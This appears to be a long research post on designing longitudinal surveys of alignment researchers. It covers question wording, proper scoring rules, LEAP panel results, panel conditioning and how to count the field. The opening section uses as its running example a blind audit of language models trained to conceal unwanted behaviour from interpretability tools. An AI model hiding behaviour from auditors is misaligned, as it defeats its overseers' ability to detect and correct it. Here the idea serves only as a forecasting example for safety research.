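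CaML's statement that deceptive AIs "will be able to hide unwanted behaviours" from interpretability tools gives no frequency. It is close to certain if one model hiding one behaviour once is enough, but open to serious dispute if the tools have to fail most of the time. The 84% of forum voters who agreed may have included many people with each reading.

A more definite version needs a date, a threshold and a judge. For instance:

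"By 31 December 2028, someone will publish a blind test in which auditors use mechanistic interpretability tools on at least 20 language models, half of them trained to conceal an unwanted behaviour. In the first such test, the auditors will identify at least 80% of the concealing models and wrongly flag at most 10% of the others."

The resolution rule would also require that the auditors did not train the models and could not question them, so that any success comes from the tools. By the end of March 2029, three judges named before the first wave would decide the outcome by majority vote.

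This version still combines two questions. A researcher might think there is a 40% chance that anyone publishes such a test and a 70% chance that the tools pass if someone does. She would then give the whole statement a 28% chance, which looks pessimistic even though she thinks the tools would probably pass. It is better to ask for the two probabilities separately, and to void the second question if no one publishes a test.

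When a survey repeats a question about whether something will happen by a fixed date, the answers can fall just because the date is closer. Suppose a researcher gives an event a 20% chance of happening in any given year. In January 2027, her credence that it will happen by the end of 2032 is 1 − 0.8^6, or 74%. If it hasn't happened a year later and she still says 20% a year, the figure is 67%, though she is no more pessimistic about the work. A rolling window, such as the "next two years" in both *Expert Survey* and CaML's polls, avoids that drop but covers a different period each time. A fixed date is better because the question eventually has an answer, and organisers can allow for the approaching deadline by also asking for the chance per year.

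A precise question can miss part of what the survey is meant to measure. Models deliberately trained to hide something may be easier to catch than a model that learned to hide things by itself, so a respondent could be confident that interpretability tools will pass the test and equally confident that they will fail when it matters. The broad question about what interpretability will contribute therefore still belongs in the survey, even though no judge could settle it.

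### Why being right is hard to reward

Most of what researchers believe about agendas will never be clearly shown to be right or wrong. These beliefs concern systems that do not exist yet, and if those systems arrive and cause no disaster, people will disagree about whether to credit interpretability, better training, careful deployment or luck. Many of the people best placed to judge will have spent their careers on one of these approaches.

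A question with a clear answer lets organisers reward accuracy. The usual tool is the Brier score, the squared difference between a person's credence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a researcher believes the auditors have a 70% chance of passing the test. If she says 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she says 90% to support her friends' project, it is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. Saying 50% to seem balanced also gives 0.25. A scoring rule is called proper if, as here, people always get their best expected score by stating what they believe.

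All of this requires an outcome to put into the formula. Nobody can calculate a score this decade for the claim that interpretability will greatly reduce the risk from systems built in the 2040s, and perhaps nobody ever can. The scoring therefore doesn't penalize a researcher who shades her answer to please her employer. Some schemes, such as the Bayesian truth serum, pay people according to how their answers compare with other people's answers and predictions. These can encourage honesty under certain assumptions, but they cannot show who was right.

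### Milestones and conditional questions

One way round this is to ask about something nearer in time. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a question based on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how long a software task AI models can complete. Task length is the time a human expert would need. The institute asked experts to forecast the longest task that a model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

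Few questions about agendas will resolve that fast. Organisers should also record when each person responds, because in this case anyone who replied in the last three days could have seen most of the answer.

A milestone can be easy to judge and still be a poor guide to the larger belief. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round of a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that asks published AI researchers when machines will reach various abilities. Between 2022 and 2023, forecasts for 32 specific tasks moved earlier by an average of one year, while the forecast for high-level machine intelligence, which means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, moved 13 years earlier. Many of the 32 tasks were already expected within a decade, so their dates had less room to move, but anyone who tracked only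 those tasks would have missed most of the change.

Conditional questions connect the milestone to the larger belief. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot with the same institute in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how AI would affect society given certain hypothetical evaluation results. An alignment panel could ask each researcher for her credence that interpretability will prevent serious harm if the blind test succeeds, and her credence if it fails. Her answers would record how much the result should change her belief, before she knows the result or her colleagues' reactions to it. Only one of the two outcomes can occur, so nobody can check her answer for the other, and the question about harm may never be resolved either.

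Readers also tend to overlook the condition in a conditional forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then for the year this would happen if it did. The median expert answers were 80% and 2050. Someone who gave those answers would see only a 40% chance of it happening by 2050 (half of 80%), so "experts expect AGI by 2050" would be a misleading summary.

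### The LEAP wording error

That AGI question uses another substitute, the judgment of a future group of experts. This method is attractive for alignment because it can give almost any vague question an answer on a known date. In 2025, it also led the institute to misreport one of LEAP's most quotable results.

The survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) reproduces the question, which asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario. The institute at first reported this predicted share of panelists as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

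A share of votes is different from a probability. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* used the example of an election, where a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't give her probability of winning.

titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, worked out how far apart the numbers could be. Imagine an expert who really does think rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects most panelists to choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid, and with 20% probability if it isn't, since panels make mistakes. Her probability that "rapid" wins the vote is 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%.

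Suppose, again following titotal, that the panel has 57 members, of whom 49 would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid and 13 if it weren't. The organisers score her forecast of the share by its squared error, so her best answer is the weighted average of the two cases, about 21 members or 37% of the panel. (titotal gives 20 members and 35%.) If they scored it by its absolute error instead, her best answer would be the more likely case, 13 members or 23%, even though her opinion of AI progress hadn't changed.

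Probably few respondents did this arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, most of it describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster later said he had misread it. Presumably some people gave a vote share and others gave their own probability of rapid progress. If so, correcting the report can't fully repair the data, because nobody knows which kind of answer each person gave.

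The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. titotal thanked the team for listening and credited Yarrow Bouchard with spotting the mistake.

Ezra Karger of the institute defended the design. He said that the organisers want to check the panel's accuracy later, and that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count votes. He also gave the example of Bob, a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens, and argued that asking Bob what his peers will say separates his own view from the group's. titotal agreed that some questions need to be scorable but doubted that one question could separate the two views. If Bob says 50%, he may think that rapid progress is as likely as not and that the panel is reliable, or he may think that the panel answers at random. titotal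 suggested asking directly for the probability of each scenario, and then asking what the panel will say.

Karger also argued that the mistake had no large effect on the report's main findings, which titotal thought was a fair point. The same mistake would matter much more in a survey of research agendas, which is supposed to separate evidence from herding. Suppose organisers ask what share of alignment researchers will say in 2032 that interpretability was worth the effort. A researcher hears that a large funder is about to stop funding it. She thinks the work is as sound as ever, but she expects her colleagues to follow the funder, so she lowers her forecast from 60% to 35%. Reporting that forecast as her own credence would make it look as if she had lost confidence in interpretability, when she had only predicted that her colleagues would.

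A forecast of colleagues' future support for an agenda is useful when the survey also asks directly whether the agenda will work. If a respondent gives interpretability a 60% chance of working but expects only 35% of her colleagues to keep supporting it, she probably thinks the field is about to make a mistake, and the organisers can ask her why.

### Two near-identical questions, decades apart

Since 2016, AI Impacts has in effect been testing how wording changes answers. It asks some respondents when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when all occupations will be fully automatable in the same sense. It tells both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption. The two events should be close together, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The table gives the year by which respondents, taken together, saw a 50% chance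 of each. The 2022 and 2023 figures come from Grace and colleagues. Those for the newest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
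| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. One possible cause is that only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations question also came after several others about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made people think about obstacles. Some respondents may also have pictured employers replacing their staff, despite the instruction. Respondents in a hurry could have missed that instruction, since even Sarma and colleagues, who were reviewing such surveys professionally, wrote that the occupations estimate requires economic deployment as well as capability.

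A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Grace and colleagues asked a random half of respondents for the year in which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. For the tasks question, answers to the first version put a 50% chance 17 years away, compared with 34 years for the second.

The trend still shows despite all this, as long as the wording stays the same. Both dates moved earlier in both of the later surveys. But suppose one organisation had asked only about tasks in 2023 and another only about occupations in 2024. The expected date of full automation would have seemed to move 51 years later, from 2047 to 2098, even though the answers to each question were getting earlier.

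Small editorial changes also matter. The 2022 tasks date, which AI Impacts originally reported as 2059, became 2060 after minor changes to the code and data cleaning. *Expert Survey* prints its tractability statement in two slightly different forms, one about progress on "this issue" and the other on the area's "underlying challenges". Anyone repeating that survey would first have to find out which version respondents saw.

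### When the agendas themselves change

Even if organisers keep a question's wording the same, the way the field groups its research can still change between surveys. AE Studio's list, which followed an earlier edition of Arb Research's *Shallow review*, put evaluations and interpretability in one group. The 2025 edition gives interpretability its own division, called white-box safety, and puts many other methods under black-box safety. Some researchers would draw the boundary elsewhere. Steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal representations while it runs, is listed under black-box safety. The entry on unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, describes it as a mixture of both.

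A catalogue should change in this way because it is meant to describe the field as it is now. In a survey, the same change can create a false trend. If researchers rate interpretability at 60 and evaluations at 40, a combined category scores 50. If the survey splits the category the next year, interpretability appears to have gained ten points, even though researchers rate it the same as before.

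The simplest protection is to define each agenda, including what it leaves out, and show the same definition in every wave. The definition of interpretability, for example, could include attempts to work out what a model's internal parts compute and exclude steering. Organisers can also ask about fairly small, stable areas of work and combine the answers into whatever categories are current. They can't split the work very finely, though, as *Expert Survey* found when it divided 53 people among 105 areas.

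A definition will eventually become obsolete, and the organisers will then need a bridging wave, in which they ask the question in both the old and new wording. Suppose the same people, in the same month, give an average answer of 48% to the old wording and 60% to the new. A year later, the average for the new wording is 55%, so confidence has fallen by five points. Without the bridging wave, the series would go from 48% to 55% and appear to show a seven-point rise.

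The organisers can give both versions to everyone or give each version to a random half. With 80 researchers and a standard deviation of 25 points in their answers, splitting them in half would give the difference between versions a standard error of about 5.6 points, which is too coarse for a 12-point gap. Asking everyone both questions is far more precise if the difference between a person's two answers varies little from person to person. If that difference has a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error is about 1.1 points. But people who see both versions may make their answers match, so the organisers should put unrelated questions in between and vary which version comes first.

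Asking the old and new wordings together in only one wave may not be enough to link their results. In 2022, the answers to AI Impacts' questions about tasks and occupations were 104 years apart. If AI Impacts had then dropped the occupations question and estimated its result by adding 104 years to the tasks date, it would have reported 2151 for 2023 and 2146 for 2024. Respondents actually said 2116 and 2098. The gap between two wordings can change as opinion shifts, so organisers who retire a question should ask it again every few waves to check the gap.

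## Following the same researchers over time

Even if organisers never change a question, the average answer can change because different people answer it. Suppose 100 researchers estimate the probability that auditors with interpretability tools will pass a blind test. Seventy say 40% and thirty say 10%, for an average of 31%. Before the next survey, the thirty who said 10% drop out and thirty new people join, who all say 60%. The seventy who stayed still say 40%. The average rises 15 points to 46%, although nobody has changed their mind.

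In a repeated cross-section, this would look like growing confidence, and readers would start looking for the experiment that caused it.

### Separating changed minds from changed membership

Call the people who answered both times stayers, those who answered only the first time leavers, and those who answered only the second time joiners. The change in the average is then the sum of three parts:

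- the stayers' average change
- the joiners' share of the second wave × (joiners' average − stayers' second average)
- the leavers' share of the first wave × (stayers' first average − leavers' average)

In the example, the stayers contribute nothing. The joiners add 0.3 × (60 − 40), or 6 points, and losing the leavers adds 0.3 × (40 − 10), or 9 points.

Changes of mind and changes in membership can also move the average in opposite directions. If the stayers' average had fallen from 40% to 35%, the overall average would still have risen from 31% to 42.5%, with the stayers contributing −5 points, the joiners 7.5 and the leavers 9. A repeated cross-section would show confidence rising even though the researchers who answered both times had become less confident on average.

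An organiser could instead multiply the stayers' change by their share of the sample, which turns −5 into −3.5, and attribute the other 15 points to joiners replacing leavers. Both versions add up to 11.5, so the organiser has to choose one and keep to it. The first is easier to read because the stayers' part is how much they changed.

Whether a change of membership is an error depends on why it happened. If the thirty sceptics were just busy that month, the rise only reflects who replied. If they had left the field and employers had hired thirty enthusiasts, alignment researchers as a group really would be more confident, and a funder who wants to know the field's opinion would need the 46% figure. But crediting a paper with the extra confidence would be a mistake, because it would have come from hiring.

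### Fresh samples and matched panels

The AI Impacts surveys of machine-learning researchers include questions about alignment as a whole. The organisers present an argument by Stuart Russell about why advanced AI might be dangerous, then ask how hard the problem is compared with other problems in AI. In 2023, more than half of respondents called it harder or much harder.

The AI Impacts survey is a repeated cross-section, and the pool of people invited has changed. AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences for the 2022 round and from six publication venues for 2023. If researchers who publish at the added venues think differently about alignment, the answers could shift for that reason alone. Comparing only authors from the original two conferences would remove this difference, but most of them would still be different people each time.

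The comparison with other problems also makes a trend harder to interpret. A researcher who thinks alignment is exactly as hard as it was last year could still change her answer from "as hard" to "harder" because AI systems solved other problems faster than she expected. Her answer also wouldn't show which agenda she thinks has the best chance.

Few surveys have followed the same AI experts over time. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) identified only one earlier group of experts with repeated answers. Its members took the first AI Impacts survey in 2016 and then one of two later surveys. Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran one in 2019, and Zach Stein-Perlman and Katja Grace reported the other in 2022. Each team compared the repeat respondents' new answers with their 2016 answers.

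Zhang's matched respondents, who answered in both 2016 and 2019, moved their combined date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small to rule out random variation. Researchers first contacted in 2019 gave 2060, close to the answer from the 2016 survey, though under a slightly different definition. Comparing only the two separate samples would have missed the possible shift toward later dates.

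Matched panels take little extra work because the first wave already exists, but they tend to be small. Suppose 1,000 researchers receive two unrelated surveys and a tenth of them answer each. If the decisions to answer are independent, only about ten people will answer both. In practice more will, because some people like answering surveys, but those people will then make up most of the panel. With only two surveys, three years apart, the organisers would also miss a researcher who lost confidence in an agenda in the first year and regained it in the third.

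The PhilPapers survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers run, has a longer gap, from 2009 to 2020. It asks professional philosophers for their positions on questions such as free will and the existence of God. In eleven years many philosophers retire and departments hire others, so the profession's averages could move a long way even if nobody reconsidered anything. Some philosophers answered both times, and comparing their two sets of answers helps to separate changes of mind from turnover.

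Philosophers are a useful comparison for alignment researchers because experiments rarely settle philosophical questions. If philosophers' views drift noticeably over a decade, a similar drift among alignment researchers could be explained without new experimental results. The comparison is rough because philosophers say whether they accept or lean towards a position rather than giving a probability.

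The organisers of a survey of alignment researchers could plan from the start to match each person's answers across rounds. Each person would keep the same code in every round, so the organisers wouldn't need to know anyone's name. Someone outside the team can hold the list linking names to codes, and the organisers can receive only the codes and answers.

### Why a panel can detect smaller changes

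Two fresh samples can differ by several points just because one happened to include more optimists. In a panel, organisers compare each person's answers with their own earlier ones, so lasting differences between optimists and pessimists cancel out.

The size of the gain depends on the correlation between people's answers in the two waves. The correlation is high if the people who were most confident in the first wave are still the most confident in the second. It can be high even when everyone's answer has changed. If every member's answer fell by exactly 15 points, the correlation would be 1.

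Let σ be the standard deviation of credences, ρ the correlation between waves and n the number of people in each wave. The standard error of the average change in a panel is:

σ × √(2(1 − ρ) / n)

For two separate samples, ρ is zero, so the standard error of the change is σ × √(2/n). The true change has to be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% significance level.

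With a standard deviation of 25 points, a correlation of 0.7 and 100 people, the panel's standard error is 25 × √(0.6/100), or about 1.9 points, so the panel can detect an average change as small as about 5.4 points. Two separate samples of 100 have a standard error of about 3.5 points and can detect only changes of about 9.9 points or more.

| Design, with 100 answers in each wave | Smallest average change detected at 80% power |
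|---|---|
| Two separate samples | 9.9 points |
| 70 people stay and 30 are replaced, all answers used | 7.1 points |
| The same survey, only the 70 stayers used | 6.5 points |
| All 100 people stay | 5.4 points |

The estimate in the third row is more precise than the one in the second because the thirty replacements add more noise than information to the simple comparison. A survey that replaces some of its members should therefore separately report the change among those who stayed.

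To match the panel of 100, a repeated cross-section would need about 333 respondents in each wave. If only a tenth of the people invited took part, as in *Expert Survey*, the organisers would have to invite more than 3,000 each time. There probably aren't that many alignment researchers.

The correlation of 0.7 is an assumption, and the gain from following the same people depends heavily on it. If the correlation is 0.9, the panel of 100 can detect a change of 3.1 points. If it is 0.3, perhaps because people answered carelessly, the smallest detectable change is 8.3 points, which is only slightly better than with two separate samples.

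Differences between groups have to be larger to be detected. Suppose half of the 100 researchers depend on a funder that has just closed its interpretability programme, and the organisers want to know whether these grantees lost more confidence than the rest. With a correlation of 0.7, the organisers could detect a difference of about 11 points between the two groups' changes, so they could still miss a moderate effect of funding. With two separate samples, the difference would have to be about 20 points.

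### How LEAP works

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts, comes closest to the design an alignment survey would need. Murphy and colleagues describe it as the first continuous panel survey of AI experts. LEAP launched as a three-year project and completed ten waves between June 2025 and July 2026.

In the first three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy experts. LEAP also surveyed 60 superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public in those waves.

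Each wave has five or six forecasting questions, with background information and past figures where they exist. Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing. Experts' explanations averaged 92 words. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

An expert who completes all twelve surveys expected in a year receives $2,000, and a superforecaster receives half as much. This fee doesn't depend on accuracy, but panelists can also win prizes for accurate forecasts. The organisers judge accuracy with proper scoring rules. Separate prizes go to the best written explanations, and the organisers keep the criteria for these secret so that panelists can't tailor their explanations to them.

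Written reasons can help show why somebody changed her mind. In its May and June 2026 wave, LEAP asked when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model on safety grounds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), people who expected this soon cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model. If one of them had given a much later date in an earlier wave, she would have named a dated event that might explain the change, though people can be wrong about what persuaded them.

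A panel also links each person's answers to different questions. Murphy and colleagues want to see whether people who forecast the near future accurately hold different views about the long run. Researchers who correctly predicted interpretability results a year ahead could be worth a closer look when they disagree with their colleagues about the 2030s.

LEAP's early results show that identifying such people takes many questions. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI model would solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that a model scored 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that this was five problems out of 15. Each problem is worth nearly seven percentage points, so two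 or three could decide who looks like the better forecaster.

### LEAP's first repeated question

In April and May 2026, nine months after the first wave, LEAP repeated its first question, about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panelists answer on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which places credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Each panelist divides 100% probability among the levels, and their expected level is the probability-weighted average.

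The Forecasting Research Institute matched 264 experts and superforecasters who had answered both times.

| Group | Expected level, 2025 | Expected level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The experts' average forecast rose by 0.20 on a ten-level scale, but individual changes varied much more. While 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. These larger changes nearly cancelled out in the average.

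It isn't clear whether those percentages cover only the 264 forecasters or also the public. If the changes followed a bell curve, with 15% rising by more than one level and 11% falling by more than one, the average rise would be only about 0.08 levels. That is close to the public's average and well below those of the experts and superforecasters. The percentages may therefore include the public, but they could also cover only the forecasters if many of them had small rises.

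The people whose answers fell are especially interesting because AI systems improved quickly in those nine months, so one might expect nearly all large changes to be upward. These people may have looked at other evidence, such as slow adoption by businesses, or drawn a different conclusion from the same evidence. Some may simply have answered less carefully the second time. Their written reasons could help distinguish these explanations, but someone who saw only the average wouldn't know to check them.

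The share of matched experts whose most likely level was 8, the "technology of the century", rose from 38% to 53%. The net rise doesn't show which levels people came from, since they could have moved up from level 7, down from level 9, or both. A table of each person's answers in the first and second surveys would show this, and it would be just as useful for a survey of agendas. If interpretability gained ten supporters in a year, the organisers could see whether those people had previously backed evaluations, theory or nothing in particular.

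A person's view can also change without changing her expected level. Suppose she was certain of level 8 in 2025 and by 2026 gives levels 6 and 10 a 50% chance each. Her expected level is still 8, although she is no longer certain of the outcome.

The same comparison is possible without matching individual respondents. In the first wave, experts gave an average 32% chance that AI would reach at least level 9. In the eighth, the published figures for levels 9 and 10 add up to 35%. These figures also suggest a small rise, but they don't show that some people's answers fell by more than a level.

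### What LEAP has not asked

LEAP surveys four groups of AI experts, who are computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts. Alignment researchers are not a separate group, but some probably take part. Twenty of the industry experts in the first three waves worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and some of the policy experts worked for organisations concerned with AI risk. Still, an average over all four groups would be weak evidence of what alignment researchers think.

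LEAP also does not appear to have asked whether any alignment method will work. The first three waves covered general progress, scientific discovery, and adoption and social effects. The fourth covered AI research and development, with questions about coding scores, junior hiring, company valuations and data centres. The next three covered robotics, the economy, and security and geopolitics. The eighth asked about AGI and AI's overall impact. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the tenth wave, which covered benefits such as longer lives and economic growth.

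The closest question, in the ninth wave, was about the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert forecast was 10% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid up to 2030, and 2% if it is slow. A panelist's answer presumably depends on her opinion of alignment research, but also on her views on war, regulation and how quickly companies will deploy AI. If she never expected interpretability to matter much, she could lose all confidence in it without changing her forecast.

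Adding an alignment question would be easy, since the institute invites suggestions from the public. The results would be most useful if the institute reported alignment researchers' answers separately. Most of the AI experts in Field's survey barely knew what scalable oversight was, so an average across the whole panel would include many guesses.

### When the survey changes the people in it

Panel conditioning is the change in respondents that comes from taking part in earlier waves of a survey. By the time LEAP repeated its first question, an expert who had taken part in every wave had answered between 34 and 41 other forecasting questions. For each one, she had received background information and explained her reasoning. This may well have made her a better forecaster, but it also made her less like an expert who had not been surveyed.

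A single question could cause conditioning in an alignment survey. A researcher who has never thought about agent foundations might give it a 20% chance of working, feel embarrassed that she knows so little, and read three papers. In the next survey she answers 35%. Her new estimate is better informed, but the rise doesn't show that the field has become more optimistic about agent foundations, because her colleagues were never asked the question that prompted her to read those papers.

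Conditioning can also make people look more stable than they are. A panelist who remembers saying 60% may say it again because she doesn't want to seem fickle. Such repetition raises the correlation between waves, which makes the survey look more precise under the formula even though it has become worse at detecting changes of mind. Showing people their previous answers would prevent some accidental changes but also make people more tempted to repeat themselves. Organisers could show previous answers to a random half of the panel and check whether that half changes less.

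Panelists may also learn which answers make the survey shorter. If they have to explain every credence in writing but don't have to explain "I don't know", some will learn to answer "I don't know". LEAP's prizes for good explanations give people a reason to keep writing them.

A panel's published results can influence its members too. Murphy and colleagues published LEAP's first results in November 2025, including the experts' 32% chance of at least level 9. Any panelist could have read them before answering the question again in April. Over the same nine months, the gap in expected level between experts and superforecasters narrowed from 0.36 to 0.17. The superforecasters may have moved towards the experts because they had seen the experts' answers, or both groups may have responded to the same news.

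Members of the public had also answered the question before, and their answers rose by only 0.07. This is weak evidence that having answered before does not by itself push people's answers up. But experts and superforecasters spend longer on each survey and probably read more about AI between waves, so taking part could affect them more.

Fresh respondents can show how much conditioning has occurred. Suppose 150 researchers agree to join a panel. The organisers choose 100 at random to start this January and ask the other 50 to wait until next January. The first group's average credence in interpretability falls from 50% to 38% over the year. The 50 who waited average 43% in their first survey.

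Because the organisers formed the two groups at random, both should have started at about 50% and heard the same news. The best estimate is that events account for 7 points of the fall and conditioning for 5. If some of the first group dropped out, the organisers would have to check whether those people had given unusual answers in the first January.

With groups this small, though, the difference of 5 points has a standard error of about 4.3, so it could easily be due to chance. The organisers would have an 80% chance of detecting conditioning only if it moved the average by about 12 points or more. They could detect smaller effects by combining the comparison across several agendas and years, provided they expect conditioning to work in the same direction each time.

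Holding back people who have already agreed to join is better than recruiting 50 new people a year later. The later recruits might have entered the field since the first wave or agreed to join because of the panel's published results, so they could differ from the first group even if being surveyed had no effect.

### Replacing some of the panel at a time

A fixed panel gradually stops representing a growing field. If the number of alignment researchers doubled in three years, at least half of them would have had no chance to join a panel recruited at the start. The panel's confidence in interpretability might hold steady while most of the newcomers, who weren't surveyed, preferred evaluations.

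In a rotating panel, organisers replace some of the members at each wave. The newcomers keep the sample up to date and allow organisers to check regularly for conditioning, while the remaining members' answers show who has changed their mind. The replacement schedule determines the periods over which the survey can track individual changes. If a panel of 100 ran four waves a year and each member stayed for four consecutive waves, 75 people would remain from one wave to the next but none would remain a year later, so the survey could not measure individual changes over a full year.

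The United States government's monthly household survey of employment handles this problem by giving households a break. Each household answers for four months, leaves for eight and returns for another four. Three-quarters of the sample is therefore the same from one month to the next, and half from one year to the next.

The field of alignment research is too small for a panel to replace 25 members every quarter. That would require 100 new researchers a year, and if a tenth of those invited agreed to join, the organisers would have to invite 1,000 people annually. Keeping most members for several years and replacing about twenty a year would be more practical, and some of the replacements could be people new to the field.

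The organisers should also keep surveying members who change jobs. A researcher who loses faith in interpretability may leave AI safety altogether. If the organisers drop her because she no longer works in the field, they will miss her change of mind.

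## Who answers and who drops out

Organisers have to decide who should be on the panel before they can address dropout. Nobody keeps a register of alignment researchers, and defensible definitions give totals from several hundred to almost ten thousand.

### Counting alignment researchers

A narrow definition covers staff at organisations known for technical safety research, who numbered about 600 full-time equivalents in September 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. Roughly 500 more people did non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The figure of 600 is a sum of rough headcounts for about 70 organisations, with errors in both directions. It includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. It counts 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, while someone who works there would say 18. It also leaves out several Chinese groups and academics who study safety full-time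 outside safety organisations.

Including trainees changes the average much more than any of these errors. Research fellowships will probably train 2,000 to 2,500 newcomers in 2026. If the 600 staff give interpretability an average credence of 40% and 2,000 trainees give it 60%, including the trainees raises the overall average to 55%.

Counting academic machine-learning researchers is even harder. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out those about AI safety or AI ethics.

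| Who counts | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Staff at known technical safety organisations, 2025 | 600 |
| The same staff plus the fellows of 2026 | 2,600 to 3,100 |
| Conference authors with two or more papers, safety keywords only | 1,233 |
| The same, plus authors who also matched ethics keywords | 3,561 |
| Conference authors with one or more papers, safety keywords only | 9,634 |

Most of the 9,634 authors in the last row had only one paper, and many may have no opinion about research agendas. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints, so their method would miss a researcher who publishes only preprints and forum posts, even if she is central to her agenda.

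Staff at the large AI companies make up about a seventh of the 600, with 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Those numbers are probably low, partly because work that makes a model safer often also makes it a better product, so it isn't obvious whose job counts. Leaving these people out would make the definition tidier but exclude many who see unpublished results.

A workable rule for a survey about agendas would be to include anyone who spent at least half of the past year on technical safety research, whatever their employer. If students meet the rule, organisers could include them but report their answers separately.

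### Finding people to invite

AE Studio recruited participants for its 2024 survey through forum posts, so it had no sampling frame (a list from which organisers choose whom to invite). Without one, it couldn't calculate a response rate. Researchers who don't read those forums also had little chance of taking part.

One reader expected the respondents to be mostly junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work, about 75% had done it for more than a year, and some worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. This is decent evidence that the respondents were alignment researchers, but they could still have been atypical of the field. Of the 93 people who chose a charity for their $40 donation, 63 picked AI Safety Camp or MATS, both of which train newcomers. That fits the reader's suspicion, although a senior researcher might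 well support a training programme too.

Gaps in the responses are easier to see when the invitation list is built from publications. *Expert Survey* spread its invitations fairly evenly across research categories, but the replies were much less even. The organisers suggest that machine-learning academics may have skewed the results towards topics popular in their field. They also say that invited experts may have forwarded the survey, in which case some of the 53 respondents were never on the list. Many respondents had written key papers and so had a professional stake in the areas they rated. Because they answered anonymously, nobody can check whether they favoured their own work.

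Organisers can also find respondents through their employers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) collects safety papers from a list of 35 labs and some individually chosen researchers. The labs include Redwood Research, where nearly everyone would qualify for an alignment survey, and Meta, where few would, so a survey that used such a list would also need to check what each person does.

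### The objections to the Summit sample

The survey at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security used the event's guest list as its sampling frame. The Centre for Effective Altruism ran the event, and critics of the survey doubted that the guests represented the field's leaders.

One critic said the organisers had selected heavily for a single cluster of views, which he guessed made up about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. He also complained that they had put widely read memos on the reading list that urged attendees to prioritise the risk of people using AI to seize power. Attendees then ranked that risk highest in the survey. He saw an echo chamber in which central figures promote an idea, the organisers poll people who have just read about it, and the results are presented as the opinion of the field's leaders.

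Another critic listed groups that he thought fell outside the cluster, including academic machine-learning researchers, supporters of a pause in AI development, and people around Anthropic. But he was more bothered by seniority, because he would call only a few people in each group key thinkers, and averaging across a gathering that large mixes their answers with those of many less influential people.

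The organisers agreed that an event about existential risk selects for people who worry about it, and thought this was fair. They accepted that the memos had probably swayed some attendees, but said they soon began ordering them by attendees' votes, and that some memos they had promoted at first did poorly. They also thought many people had probably answered the survey before reading the memos. They took the results as evidence that leaders in the field hold a wide range of views. An attendee who joined the discussion thought that about half of the supposedly missing groups were decently represented.

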